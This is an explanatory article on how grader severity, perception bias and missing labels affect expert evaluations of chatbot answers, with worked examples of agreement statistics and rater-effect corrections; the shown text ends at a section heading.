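# Grader bias and missing labels when experts evaluate chatbot answers

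## How experts grade chatbot answers

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text in reply to a question. Researchers and developers can quickly score a model's multiple-choice answers against an answer key, but they have no key for a free-text reply to a worried patient. They therefore ask people to judge such replies, and they ask professionals such as doctors, nurses or psychiatrists when a wrong reply could hurt someone. People then treat the resulting scores as correct. They cite them as evidence that one model beats another or that a model is good enough for patients, and they check automated graders against them.

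A grader is a person who labels chatbot answers, and an expert grader has professional training in the subject. A label is one grader's judgement of one answer on one criterion, such as accuracy. The rubric is the written set of criteria and the scale that graders apply.

Most of the evidence comes from medicine. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people graded model answers about health. In 51 of them, all the graders were clinicians from a single specialty. Panels generally had five members or fewer, and they usually used a 5-point scale or a rubric that the researchers had created for that study.

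### One evaluation from start to finish

*Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its procedure in enough detail to follow step by step. The study covers vascular surgery (surgery on blood vessels) and the care around an operation.

Two investigators turned recommendations from clinical guidelines into 22 plain-English patient questions, such as whether to stop aspirin before surgery. They fixed the wording before querying any chatbot so that they could not adjust the questions to the answers. On 28 and 29 May 2026, they put every question to five public chatbots, opening a new chat each time and keeping the first complete reply, for a total of 110 answers. They never asked the same chatbot the same question twice, so the scores reflect only one possible answer from each chatbot to each question.

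The rubric combined established instruments for judging health information with two short scales created for the study. On the first, the Guideline Concordance Score, an answer earned 2 if it matched the guideline with suitable qualifications, 1 if it matched in part but left things out, and 0 if it contradicted the guideline or was misleading. The second rated potential risk to the patient, also from 0 to 2.

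Two vascular surgeons with more than ten years of clinical experience graded the answers after a calibration session on borderline examples. The answers were shuffled and carried no model names or branding. Each surgeon labelled all 110 answers alone. If they had conferred first, their labels would have been closer to one opinion than two.

In many studies, researchers then merge the labels by averaging them or taking a majority vote. Zhong and colleagues used adjudication, in which discussion or a further expert settles disagreements. In their study, a senior surgeon with more than twenty years of experience determined the final scores. For guideline concordance, 107 of the 110 answers received the top mark. The researchers warned that this clustering at the top of the scale rules out conclusions about safety. When nearly every answer gets full marks, the scale cannot separate good answers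 from adequate ones, whoever does the grading. An average over such labels also depends on how strict the graders were and whether any labels are missing.

### One answer in different formats

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore knee. The chatbot replies that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding, that paracetamol is usually the better choice, and that the patient should check with a pharmacist. This advice is sound, but it leaves out the warning signs of a bleed and the fact that taking paracetamol regularly can strengthen the effect of warfarin.

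A grader using a 5-point scale reads a statement such as "the answer is correct" and marks how far they agree with it. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians rate answers this way for correctness, relevance and the communication of risks, on a scale from "disagree" to "agree". One physician might give the warfarin answer a 5 for correctness while another, who wanted the caveat about paracetamol, might give it a 4, and both would have followed the instructions. Bologna and colleagues later reduced the five steps to three because they found that fine distinctions, such as between "agree" and "partially agree", introduced variability and added nothing of value.

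A met/not-met format replaces the scale with a narrow yes-or-no question. In HealthBench, a medical evaluation dataset from OpenAI, a physician sees a conversation, a model's answer and one written criterion, and decides whether the answer meets it. The warfarin answer meets "advises against ibuprofen" and fails "names signs of bleeding that need urgent care". If nobody wrote a criterion about paracetamol, leaving it out does not lower the answer's score. Physicians still have to use judgement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these labels from 186 physicians, usually two to a case, and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

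In a pairwise choice, the grader compares two answers and picks the better one. The warfarin answer might be paired with one that is twice as long, has neat headings, lists every sign of a bleed, and adds that a few days of ibuprofen with food will do no harm. A grader who values completeness could well pick the longer answer, even though its ibuprofen advice is dangerous.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this format in *MedArena*, a platform they built for clinicians. A clinician types a question, sees replies from two randomly chosen models, and votes for A, B, a tie or neither. The researchers turn the votes into a ranking by fitting a Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each chatbot a strength *s* and sets the probability that A beats B at 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B)). Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the clinicians' votes most likely. The ranking is purely relative,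 so a chatbot can come first even if every chatbot gives poor advice.

The choice of format changes what the evaluation measures, even with the same graders and the same answers. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) had clinicians use one platform to pick the better of two answers and to score each answer from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. In 39% to 46% of votes, depending on the criterion, the winning answer scored no higher than the loser. Most of these were ties, which are bound to be common on a five-step scale, and clinicians picked an answer they had rated strictly worse on a given criterion in only 2% to 4% of votes. Their preferences therefore rarely contradicted their safety scores but often carried no information about them, which is a problem for anyone who reads a preference ranking as a safety ranking.

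### Random error, and what "perception bias" covers

Every label mixes the quality of the answer with facts about the grader. As a rough equation:

label = quality + bias + random error

Random error occurs when graders misread a sentence, get tired, or choose arbitrarily between a 3 and a 4. It raises scores as often as it lowers them, so averaging reduces it. If the random error in one label is typically 0.8 points, the mean of four independent labels is typically off by 0.4, and the mean of sixteen by 0.2. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the graders share. If every grader on a panel adds half a point to long answers, the average for those answers will be half a point too high even with a hundred graders, and its narrow margin of error will make the result look more accurate than it is.

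The boundary between bias and noise depends on the panel. Borgohain and Mariathas use a scheme from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and co-authors, who call one person's steady leniency "level noise", a person's particular reaction to particular cases "pattern noise", and variation in the same person from one moment to the next "occasion noise". Across hundreds of randomly assigned graders, lenient and strict people roughly cancel out, so leniency behaves like noise. On a panel of two, it does not cancel out and biases the final score.

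"Perception bias" is a loose term for much of this. Evaluation papers seldom define it, and many write "subjectivity" instead, the limitation Yang and colleagues found most often in their 71 studies. Perception bias can be defined as a systematic skew in labels caused by how the grader sees the answer, its source or the task, rather than by the quality being graded. Several quite different problems fit this definition.

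Severity is a grader's consistent tendency to score lower or higher than others. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists grade the same 360 chatbot answers on 5-point scales. The psychiatrists' overall averages were 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64. Since they all graded the same answers, the differences must come from the graders.

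A halo effect occurs when a grader's overall impression of an answer influences their scores on every criterion. The same psychiatrists scored how severe any harm from an answer might be and how likely it was, and these scores correlated at 0.914. This is weak evidence of a halo effect, because answers that could cause severe harm may also be more likely to cause it. Better evidence comes from the scores for empathy and clear boundaries, which correlated at 0.901 for one psychiatrist and 0.051 for another. Both had read the same texts, so at least part of the link between the criteria came from the grader.

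Graders' expectations about the source can also bias their grades. In *Assessing the Accuracy, Completeness and Safety of ChatGPT-4o Responses on Pressure Injuries*, the evaluators knew that ChatGPT had written everything they graded, and the researchers listed this as a possible bias. Hiding the source is an imperfect remedy. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared ChatGPT with physicians on questions about medicines, three blinded evaluators could still reliably tell which answers came from ChatGPT.

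Length and style also influence graders, though how much is debatable. In MedArena, the preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the rest. Once Wu and colleagues accounted for other features of style, length no longer predicted the votes, but bold text and lists did. Bologna and colleagues had physicians grade some answers whole and others sentence by sentence. Answers by human doctors, which were shorter than the models' answers, scored 0.78 out of 1 for correctness when graded whole and 0.99 when graded by sentence. The researchers suspect that graders of whole answers mistook short answers for insubstantial ones. This remains a hypothesis because grading by sentence changes more than the influence of length.

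Professional outlook is the hardest of these to call a bias. On the boundaries criterion, one psychiatrist gave a high score only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, and gave an average score of 2.13. A colleague, whose average was 3.82, was satisfied if the answer did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues regard both positions as defensible, so the gap is an error only if the rubric was meant to settle which one to apply and failed to.

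### Measuring agreement

Researchers can't observe the "quality" term in the equation directly, but they can check whether graders give the same labels to the same answers, which is called inter-rater agreement. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of answers on which the labels match. Its weakness is that some matches happen by chance, and a match is less informative when chance matches are more likely.

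Take 100 answers and two graders who accept or reject each one. Both accept 80 and both reject 5. On the remaining 15 they split, with 8 that only grader A accepts and 7 that only grader B accepts. They agree on 85 answers, or 85%. But A accepts 88 answers in all and B accepts 87. If each had handed out those labels at random, both would have accepted 0.88 × 0.87 = 76.6% of the answers and both would have rejected 0.12 × 0.13 = 1.6%. So chance alone yields about 78% agreement. Cohen's kappa expresses how much of the remaining room the graders filled:

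κ = (*p*_o − *p*_e) / (1 − *p*_e)

where *p*_o is the observed agreement and *p*_e the agreement expected by chance. Here κ = (0.85 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781), or about 0.31. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

If the same graders had disagreed on the same number of answers but both accepted 43 and both rejected 42, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.70. Kappa would have been higher because rejections were more common, even though the graders were no more careful. *Understanding interobserver agreement* (2005), an introduction to kappa for physicians, lists this dependence on how common a finding is as a limitation of the statistic.

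The vascular surgeons ran into this problem with the Guideline Concordance Score. They gave identical labels to 98.2% of the answers, but their weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement more the further apart the two scores lie, was 0.491. The published figures fit a pattern in which both surgeons gave full marks to 107 answers and each marked down two, only one of which was the same answer. Chance agreement is then 96.4%, and kappa depends on the three answers that at least one surgeon marked down. Exact agreement would still be 98.2% if each surgeon had marked down one answer and the two answers were different, but kappa would fall to just below zero. It would also be 98.2% if both had marked down the same two answers and disagreed on two others, but kappa would be about 0.66. Because kappa depends on so few answers, the confidence interval that Zhong and colleagues report runs from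 about 0 to 1.

On another of their scales, a count of visible publication details such as authorship and sources, the surgeons matched exactly on only 89.1% of answers and reached a kappa of 0.898. Those scores were less concentrated at one value, and the weighted kappa gave partial credit for near misses. When one label is rare, neither percentage agreement nor kappa is much use without the counts.

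Some researchers use a different coefficient. Bologna and colleagues, for example, report Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories, however unevenly the labels are distributed. For the worked case of 100 answers, Randolph's kappa is 0.70 instead of 0.31. Readers therefore need to know which kappa each of two studies used before comparing their agreement figures.

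For scores on a scale, many studies report the intraclass correlation, or ICC. In the form that Jafari and colleagues used, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers:

ICC = answer variance / (answer variance + grader variance + residual variance)

Their pooled figure for a single psychiatrist was 0.269, so about 27% of the variation reflected the answers and the rest reflected the graders and error. The same labels gave a figure of 0.525 for the average of all three psychiatrists. Some forms of the intraclass correlation ignore a constant gap between graders, so a grader who always scores one point lower than the others doesn't reduce the figure. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, count ten forms and urge researchers to state which one they used.

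Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of graders, several types of scale and missing labels. It falls below zero when graders disagree more than they would if their scores were paired at random. The psychiatrists' alpha for boundaries was −0.203. One of them gave a 2 to 92% of the answers while another spread scores over 3, 4 and 5, which suggests that they were applying incompatible standards.

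Researchers then describe the coefficients in words, but they use different scales to do so. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System* gives two scales for kappa, an older one by Landis and Koch and a stricter one by McHugh. According to *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, McHugh worried that calling 0.61 "substantial" is misleading where errors have real consequences. For the ICC, Jafari and colleagues use Cicchetti's cut-offs, while *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* uses Koo and Li's higher ones.

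| Statistic | Scale | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Landis and Koch | fair from 0.21; moderate from 0.41; substantial from 0.61; almost perfect above 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | McHugh | minimal from 0.21; weak from 0.40; moderate from 0.60; strong from 0.80; almost perfect above 0.90 |
| ICC | Cicchetti | below 0.40 poor; 0.40–0.59 fair; 0.60–0.74 good; 0.75 and above excellent |
| ICC | Koo and Li | below 0.50 poor; 0.50–0.75 moderate; 0.75–0.90 good; above 0.90 excellent |
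| Krippendorff's alpha | Krippendorff | below 0.67 too unreliable for conclusions; 0.67 and above acceptable; 0.80 and above good |

The surgeons' 0.491 is thus "moderate" or "weak", depending on whom one cites.

Even a perfect agreement coefficient would leave open the main question of whether the ratings are correct. The statistical tutorial *Concordance Analysis* (2011) is concerned with how closely raters agree, "not whether the raters give correct ratings." Two physicians who both overlook the interaction between paracetamol and warfarin will give the invented answer a 5, and two who both like neat headings will prefer the longer, dangerous rival. Either pair can have a kappa of 1. An adjudicator who looks only at disagreements will not catch these mistakes.

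A grader with different training has a better chance of noticing what other graders miss. Zhong and colleagues had an anaesthetist grade the 25 answers about heart risk, blood thinners and anaesthesia without seeing the surgeons' scores. The anaesthetist matched the final scores on 24, and the one disagreement was over how to manage blood thinners before an operation.

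## How grader severity and missing labels change a score

The rough equation of quality, bias and random error treats bias as a single lump. Missing labels make some kinds of bias worse and leave others alone, so it helps to take the lump apart. Statisticians write the label that grader *j* gives to answer *i* as

*y*_ij = μ + *a*_i + *s*_j + (*as*)_ij + *e*_ij

The term μ is the overall mean across all answers and graders. The answer term *a*_i is how much better or worse than average the answer is. The severity term *s*_j is negative for a strict grader and positive for a lenient one. The interaction (*as*)_ij is this grader's particular reaction to this answer. For example, a pharmacist might be lenient on most answers but strict on any that mention drug doses. The error *e*_ij is whatever would change if the same grader labelled the same answer again.

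Suppose the overall mean is 3.5 and an answer is half a point better than average. A strict grader (−1.0) who dislikes its tone (−0.3) and is in a good mood (+0.3) gives it a 3. Researchers can't recover these effects from that label alone. Even with a full table of labels, if each grader sees each answer only once, they can't separate the interaction (the dislike of the tone) from the error (the mood), because either could cause an unexpectedly low label. That takes repeat labels of the same answer from the same grader, and without them researchers usually report the two together as a "residual".

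Severity is the easiest term to deal with if every grader labels every answer, because it cancels when two chatbots are compared. Both chatbots' average scores include the same μ and the same average panel severity, so subtracting one score from the other leaves the difference in average answer quality, plus whatever remains of the interactions and errors after averaging.

This works only for comparisons. A rule such as "release the chatbot if it averages at least 4" still depends on who is on the panel. Interactions don't reliably cancel either, since a grader who dislikes bullet points will lower the score of whichever chatbot uses more of them. And if the graders label different shares of A's and B's answers, the two averages no longer reflect the same panel severity.

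### When one grader stops early

Take two chatbots with ten answers each, and two graders, one lenient and one strict. Both graders prefer chatbot A by half a point.

| | Lenient grader | Strict grader | Mean of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A, all labels | 4.5 (10 labels) | 2.5 (10 labels) | 3.50 |
| Chatbot B, all labels | 4.0 (10 labels) | 2.0 (10 labels) | 3.00 |
| Chatbot B, strict grader stops after two | 4.0 (10 labels) | 2.0 (2 labels) | 3.67 |

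With full labels, A wins 3.5 to 3.0. If the strict grader grades only two of B's ten answers, B's raw mean becomes (10 × 4.0 + 2 × 2.0) / 12 = 3.67, and B wins. The result changes, though neither grader has changed their opinion, because the strict grader now supplies half of A's labels but only a sixth of B's.

Adding a grader term to the model corrects this. In this model, each label is the sum of a chatbot's level and a grader's severity, and fitting it means finding the values that come closest to the existing labels. The strict grader scores 2.0 below the lenient one on both A's and B's answers, so the fitted gap between the graders is 2.0. Subtracting one point from each of the lenient grader's labels and adding one to each of the strict grader's gives A a score of 3.5 and B a score of 3.0, the same as with full labels.

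The example favors the model because the two labels that the strict grader finished were typical. Suppose instead that they were for B's two best answers, which the lenient grader gave a 5 and the strict grader a 3. B's raw mean rises to 3.83. A model with only chatbot and grader terms puts B at 3.25, because it counts some of the effect of the two good answers as mildness in the strict grader. If the model also has a separate term for each answer, it compares the graders only on answers that both of them labelled. The gap on those answers is always 2.0, so the model puts B at 3.0 again.

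Interactions, where a grader is especially harsh on one chatbot, are harder to correct. If the strict grader would average 1.0 on chatbot B, full labels would give B a score of 2.5. With only two of that grader's labels for B, the model estimates the gap between graders mostly from chatbot A and gives B 2.83. The chatbots are still ranked correctly, but B's score is too high. A team could add a term for each pairing of grader and chatbot, but the term for the strict grader and B would be estimated from only two labels.

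### Why a label is missing

Whether a correction works depends on why the labels are missing. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) set out when an analyst can ignore the process that removed the data. Statisticians still use three categories that originated in this work, though the names are confusing. The introductory text *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates all three with a weighing scale.

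If the scale's batteries run out, the lost weights are *missing completely at random*, because every object had the same chance of being lost. Labels for chatbot answers are missing in the same way if a server fault wipes a random tenth of them. The loss makes the averages less precise but doesn't bias them.

If a scale fails more often on soft surfaces, and someone has recorded the surface each time, the weights are *missing at random*. This means that once the analyst accounts for the recorded information, the chance that a value is missing no longer depends on the value itself, though the gaps may still follow a pattern. Suppose a chatbot gives 50 short answers, 5 of them unsafe, and 50 long answers, 15 of them unsafe. The graders label every short answer but only 20 of the long ones, chosen without regard to content, and 6 of those 20 are unsafe. The raw rate is 11 in 70, or 16%, while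 the true rate is 20%. The researchers can recover the true rate by calculating the rate for each length (10% and 30%) and weighting the two equally, since half of all answers were long.

Data are *missing not at random* when the missing value itself affects whether it is missing, as when a scale fails more often on heavy objects. Graders produce this pattern when they skip answers because of the property they are supposed to grade. For example, they might skip an alarming answer because it takes an hour to check against the literature.

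The strict grader's missing labels for chatbot B are missing at random if the grader ran out of time. They are still missing at random if the grader chose to label the answers that the lenient grader had scored highest, because the lenient grader's labels are on record. They are missing not at random if the strict grader skipped answers that only they would have failed. The table of labels could look identical in all three cases, so the only way to tell which case applies is to ask the grader.

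Rubin proved that an analysis based on the likelihood (the probability of the observed data under a given model) can ignore the missing-data process if the data are missing at random and the process shares no parameters with the quantity of interest. This result applies to most of the models below. Simple fixes such as averaging the available labels generally work only if the labels are missing completely at random, an assumption that *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* describes as often unrealistic.

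### How far off a safety rate can be

Suppose that 20 of a chatbot's 100 answers are unsafe. The graders finish 90% of the safe answers but only half of the unsafe ones, so they label 72 safe answers and 10 unsafe ones. The observed unsafe rate is 10 in 82, or 12%, but the true rate is 20%. This error arises even though 82% of the answers have labels, and no one could detect it from those labels alone.

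The researchers can still find limits for the unsafe rate without assuming anything about the 18 missing labels. The rate for these 100 answers would be 10% if all 18 were safe and 28% if all 18 were unsafe, so it must lie within that range as long as the existing labels are correct. The width of the range always equals the share of missing labels, here 18 percentage points, so adding more answers doesn't narrow it if the same share of labels is missing.

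Such bounds are often too wide to settle a comparison. If a rival chatbot has a full set of labels and an unsafe rate of 15%, the bounds don't show which of the two is safer. For data missing not at random, *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* recommends a what-if analysis. If a fraction *r* of the 18 unlabelled answers is unsafe, the first chatbot's overall unsafe rate is (10 + 18*r*)%. It is worse than its rival if *r* exceeds about 28%, which means more than 5 of the 18. The comparison then depends on whether that many of the skipped answers could plausibly be unsafe, and a specialist could settle this by labelling just those 18.

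### Repairs for scores on a scale

Complete-case analysis keeps only the answers that every grader labelled. In the example with two chatbots, that leaves ten answers from A and two from B. If B's two answers are typical, A correctly wins 3.5 to 3.0, though B's score is based on only two answers. If they are B's two best, B averages 4.0 and wins. Dropping the incomplete answers removes the effect of severity, because the same graders labelled every remaining answer, but whatever determined which answers were fully labelled can still bias the result.

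Normalisation keeps every label but rescales each grader's labels separately. The usual version, the z-score, subtracts the grader's mean from each label and divides by the spread of their labels. In the original example, where the two finished labels were typical, subtracting the means is enough to restore A's lead, at 0.44 points instead of the true 0.5. The method relies on every grader having received answers of about the same quality. A grader who happened to get the worst answers will look strict, and normalising will erase a real difference in quality.

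A mixed model fits the rating equation from the start of this section by treating the answers, and often the graders too, as random draws from larger populations. It estimates how much answers and graders vary, and it pulls the estimated score of an answer with one label more strongly toward the average than that of an answer with three. This makes it a good default when missing labels are scattered and missing at random. With only two or three graders, there is little data for estimating how much graders in general vary, so giving each grader a fixed term, as in the worked example, is usually safer.

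All of these methods treat the step from 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 2 to 3. The many-facet Rasch model, which goes back to a 1989 thesis by John Michael Linacre, drops that assumption. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, write it as

log(*P*_nijk / *P*_nij(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − ρ_j − τ_jk

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that grader *j* gives answer *n* a score of *k* instead of *k* − 1 on criterion *i*. On the right, θ is the quality of the answer, δ is how demanding the criterion is, ρ is the grader's severity (positive means strict), and τ is the grader's threshold for that step. If the other terms add up to 1, a grader of average severity is about 2.7 times as likely to give a 4 as a 3, while a grader with a severity of 1 is equally likely to give either. Because each grader has their own set of thresholds,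 the model can also identify graders who rarely score outside the middle of the scale.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 6,312 ratings of news summaries released by OpenAI. Fifteen trained graders had scored the output of 19 systems from 1 to 7. T5, an older system, had the highest raw average of the language models. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the summaries written by people.

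The reshuffling shows that the ranking can depend on the analysis, but it is weaker evidence about severity than it looks. Most of the graders scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so steady severity should have shifted every system's raw average by about the same amount. Some of the reshuffling probably comes from the grader-specific bars, or from fitting the model to each system separately, which Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish did because a joint version could not produce stable estimates. They call their results a proof of concept.

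People who use Rasch models also take the unusual view that when labels don't fit, the analyst should treat the misfit as information about the graders or the criteria instead of adjusting the model until it fits (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026, *Rating the Raters*). In that paper, the graders are language models rating hate speech. On a question about violence, nine models agreed well (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758), but there was a problem that an agreement statistic would have missed. The thresholds for successive points on the scale were out of order, so a higher category did not consistently take more hatefulness to reach.

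*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that even the more flexible versions of the model in common use assume a grader is equally severe on everything they grade and from the first label to the last. A psychiatrist who grows stricter over an afternoon violates the second assumption. If such a grader works through a list in order and stops before the end, the missing labels are also the ones they would have assigned most strictly.

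### Repairs for categories

Many safety labels are categories such as "safe" and "unsafe", so measuring a grader's severity in points makes little sense. A grader can either pass an unsafe answer or fail a safe one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the rates of both errors for each grader when nobody knows the true category. They were also working on a medical problem, errors in patient records.

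The procedure starts with a guess at the true categories, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate how often each grader makes each kind of mistake. It then uses those error rates to recalculate how likely each answer is to be unsafe, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. A missing label doesn't complicate the arithmetic, because the calculation for that answer has one fewer factor.

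Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give a worked case with two categories, which can stand here for unsafe and safe. Suppose 20% of answers are unsafe. Grader 1 flags 75% of unsafe answers but also 40% of safe ones. Grader 2 flags 65% and 30%, and grader 3 flags 90% and 20%. For one answer, graders 1 and 2 say "unsafe" and grader 3 says "safe". The two possibilities then have these weights:

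unsafe: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975

safe: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

The answer has only an 11% chance of being unsafe, although two of the three graders called it unsafe. Those two raise many false alarms, while grader 3, who called it safe, rarely misses a real problem. An 11% chance of dangerous medical advice is still a good reason to have someone look again, so the probability is more useful than the more likely label.

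The method assumes that graders make mistakes independently among items with the same true category. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a project on recognising names in text in which annotators tended to miss the same difficult names. Because the annotators agreed, a Dawid–Skene model would rate their wrong labels as accurate.

MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, is a simpler model of the same kind. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues built it for online crowd workers, some of whom click at random to get paid faster (*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, 2013). The model treats each label as either a copy of the true answer or spam, and estimates how often each worker spams. On one set of language tasks, it was 93% accurate, compared with 90% for majority voting. It assumes that a grader who tries always gets the right answer, which Hovy and colleagues admit isn't realistic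 even for crowd workers. The assumption doesn't fit doctors well, because those who grade badly are usually trying.

Researchers still use it for medical answers. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, collected 2,800 answers from 28 AI systems to patients' questions about a hospital stay, and had three medical students label each one. One criterion was whether the answer contradicted the patient's notes. The students marked a contradiction in 7.3% of the individual labels. The share of answers counted as contradicting the notes was 3.6% by majority vote and 14.0% by MACE, so the rate of a serious error differed almost fourfold depending on how the same labels were combined. Nobody adjudicated the disagreements, so we can't tell which figure is closest to the true rate.

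The ranking of the 28 systems was much steadier. MACE and a simple sum of scores gave rankings that correlated at 0.69 to 0.96 (Kendall's tau, where 1 means an identical order), depending on the criterion and the number of labels. The ranking on whether an answer addressed the question barely changed when Soni and Demner-Fushman kept only one or two of the three labels per answer. However, they removed labels at random, as Hovy and colleagues did in their simulations, so neither test covers graders who skip the difficult answers.

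Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between graders. It doesn't correct scores, though it is sometimes suggested as a remedy because it can be calculated with labels missing. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example with four observers and twelve items, where 7 of the 48 possible labels are missing. The calculation compares pairs of labels within each item, so it excludes the one item that has only a single label. It uses the other 40 of the 41 labels and gives an alpha of 0.743 for unordered categories. If graders tend to skip difficult answers, those answers are the most likely to end up with a single label, and alpha will then describe agreement on the easy ones.

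| Method | Treatment of gaps | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Complete-case analysis | drops every answer with a gap | the remaining answers are typical |
| Normalisation | rescales each grader's existing labels | all graders received answers of similar quality |
| Mixed model | estimates quality and severity from the existing labels | labels missing at random; steady severity; graders share some answers |
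| Many-facet Rasch model | the same, on a log-odds scale | as for a mixed model, plus a single quality behind all criteria |
| Dawid–Skene | weights existing labels by each grader's error rates | labels missing at random; independent mistakes; most graders better than chance |
| MACE | weights existing labels by each grader's reliability | as for Dawid–Skene, plus graders who try are always right |
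| Krippendorff's alpha | ignores answers with a single label | the answers with two or more labels are typical |

In the unsafe-answers example, none of these methods would raise the figure from 12% to 20% if the 18 skipped answers have no labels at all and nothing else on record distinguishes them.

### Leaving labels out on purpose

Missing labels distort scores much less when the researchers choose in advance which labels to leave out. In a planned incomplete design, each grader labels only some of the answers, and the researchers decide which ones without regard to quality. The labels are then missing at random by design, as long as the graders label every answer they were assigned.

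Graders' assignments also need to overlap. If one doctor labels all of chatbot A's answers and another labels all of chatbot B's, no statistical model can separate the doctors' severity from the chatbots' quality. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five graders per answer and warn against groups of graders who never label anything in common.

Some of the best evidence on such designs comes from machine translation, where professional translators mark the errors in a system's output. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, 2024) divided English–German documents into seven blocks and rotated seven translators through them. Translators A, B and C took the first block, B, C and D the second, and so on around to G, A and B. Each translator did three of the seven blocks, so the project needed 43% of the labels that a full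 design would. A and D never worked on the same block, but B and C worked with both, so a model can use B and C to compare A with D.

Riley and colleagues then simulated thousands of smaller studies from this data and a similar English–Chinese set to see which designs gave repeatable rankings. They counted a ranking as stable if every significant difference in one simulated study went in the same direction in a second. Giving all systems' translations of a document to the same translator helped most. In English–German, this roughly doubled the chance of a stable ranking compared with assigning translations without that restriction. It helps because a strict translator is strict with every system, so the severity cancels within each document, as described above. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) had already recommended using the same raters across systems where possible.

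Z-score normalisation helped too, but mainly in studies with a poor design. Dividing the work evenly among the translators improved stability in English–German but reduced it in English–Chinese, where pairs of translators agreed less on single documents.

Riley and colleagues found that, with a fixed budget, labelling *n* documents once gave more stable system rankings than labelling half as many twice. The advice to have three to five graders per answer serves a different goal from ranking systems. A study with one label per answer can't measure agreement between graders, and it provides little information about any single answer, which matters if one dangerous reply is enough to rule out a chatbot. A reasonable compromise is to have every grader label a small common set and to split the rest, with the same person grading all chatbots' answers to a question.

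### What more graders can and cannot fix

Second and third opinions do make the score of an individual answer more dependable, and there is an old formula for how much. Charles Spearman and William Brown published it independently in 1910, Brown in *Some Experimental Results in the Correlation of Mental Abilities* (1910). If ρ₁ is the reliability of one grader's labels (their intraclass correlation, for example), the reliability of the average of *k* graders is

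ρ_k = *k*ρ₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ₁)

The formula turns the psychiatrists' single-grader figure of 0.269 into 3 × 0.269 / (1 + 2 × 0.269) = 0.525 for all three, which matches the published figure. Each additional grader raises the figure by less, so reaching 0.8 would take eleven such psychiatrists and reaching 0.9 would take twenty-five.

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of real panels reasonably well. In *Better Together*, graders scored reports against the standards of the US intelligence services, and the researchers computed the reliability for every panel size from 2 to 15. It was 0.498 for two graders, 0.608 for three and 0.897 for fifteen. Based on the figure for two graders, the formula predicts 0.60 for three and 0.88 for fifteen.

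The formula holds only if the graders are about equally good, their errors are independent, and every answer has all *k* labels. If some of the psychiatrists' answers had only one label, their scores would have a reliability of 0.269 while the rest had 0.525, and a single figure for the whole study would not show the difference.

Even very high reliability doesn't rule out a bias that all the graders share, because such a bias counts as a difference between answers. *Disparities in ratings of internal and external applicants*, a study of hiring, shows that averaging *J* raters divides both the variation between raters and the leftover error by *J*, but leaves the variation between applicants unchanged.

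In a hypothetical panel of doctors who all like long answers, the true quality of the answers contributes 0.6 to the variance in scores, the shared taste for length adds 0.4 unrelated to quality, and everything particular to a grader or a moment adds 2.0. The reliability of one grader is (0.6 + 0.4) / 3.0, or 0.33. Averaging twenty graders shrinks the 2.0 to 0.1 and raises reliability to 1.0 / 1.1, or 0.91, which most researchers would call excellent. But quality accounts for only 0.6 / 1.1 of the variation in those averages, or 55%, and adding more doctors could never raise that share above 60%. To find the other 40%, researchers need evidence from outside the panel's labels, such as an experiment that shows graders the same answer under two different names.

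## Experiments on what sways a grader

To measure how the stated author affects scores, researchers randomly split graders into two groups and show both the same text, telling one group that a doctor wrote it and the other that an AI did. If the groups' scores differ by more than chance would produce, the stated author caused the difference. Researchers have often run this experiment on members of the public but seldom on doctors, even though doctors' grades are the ones treated as correct.

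### When doctors see the AI label

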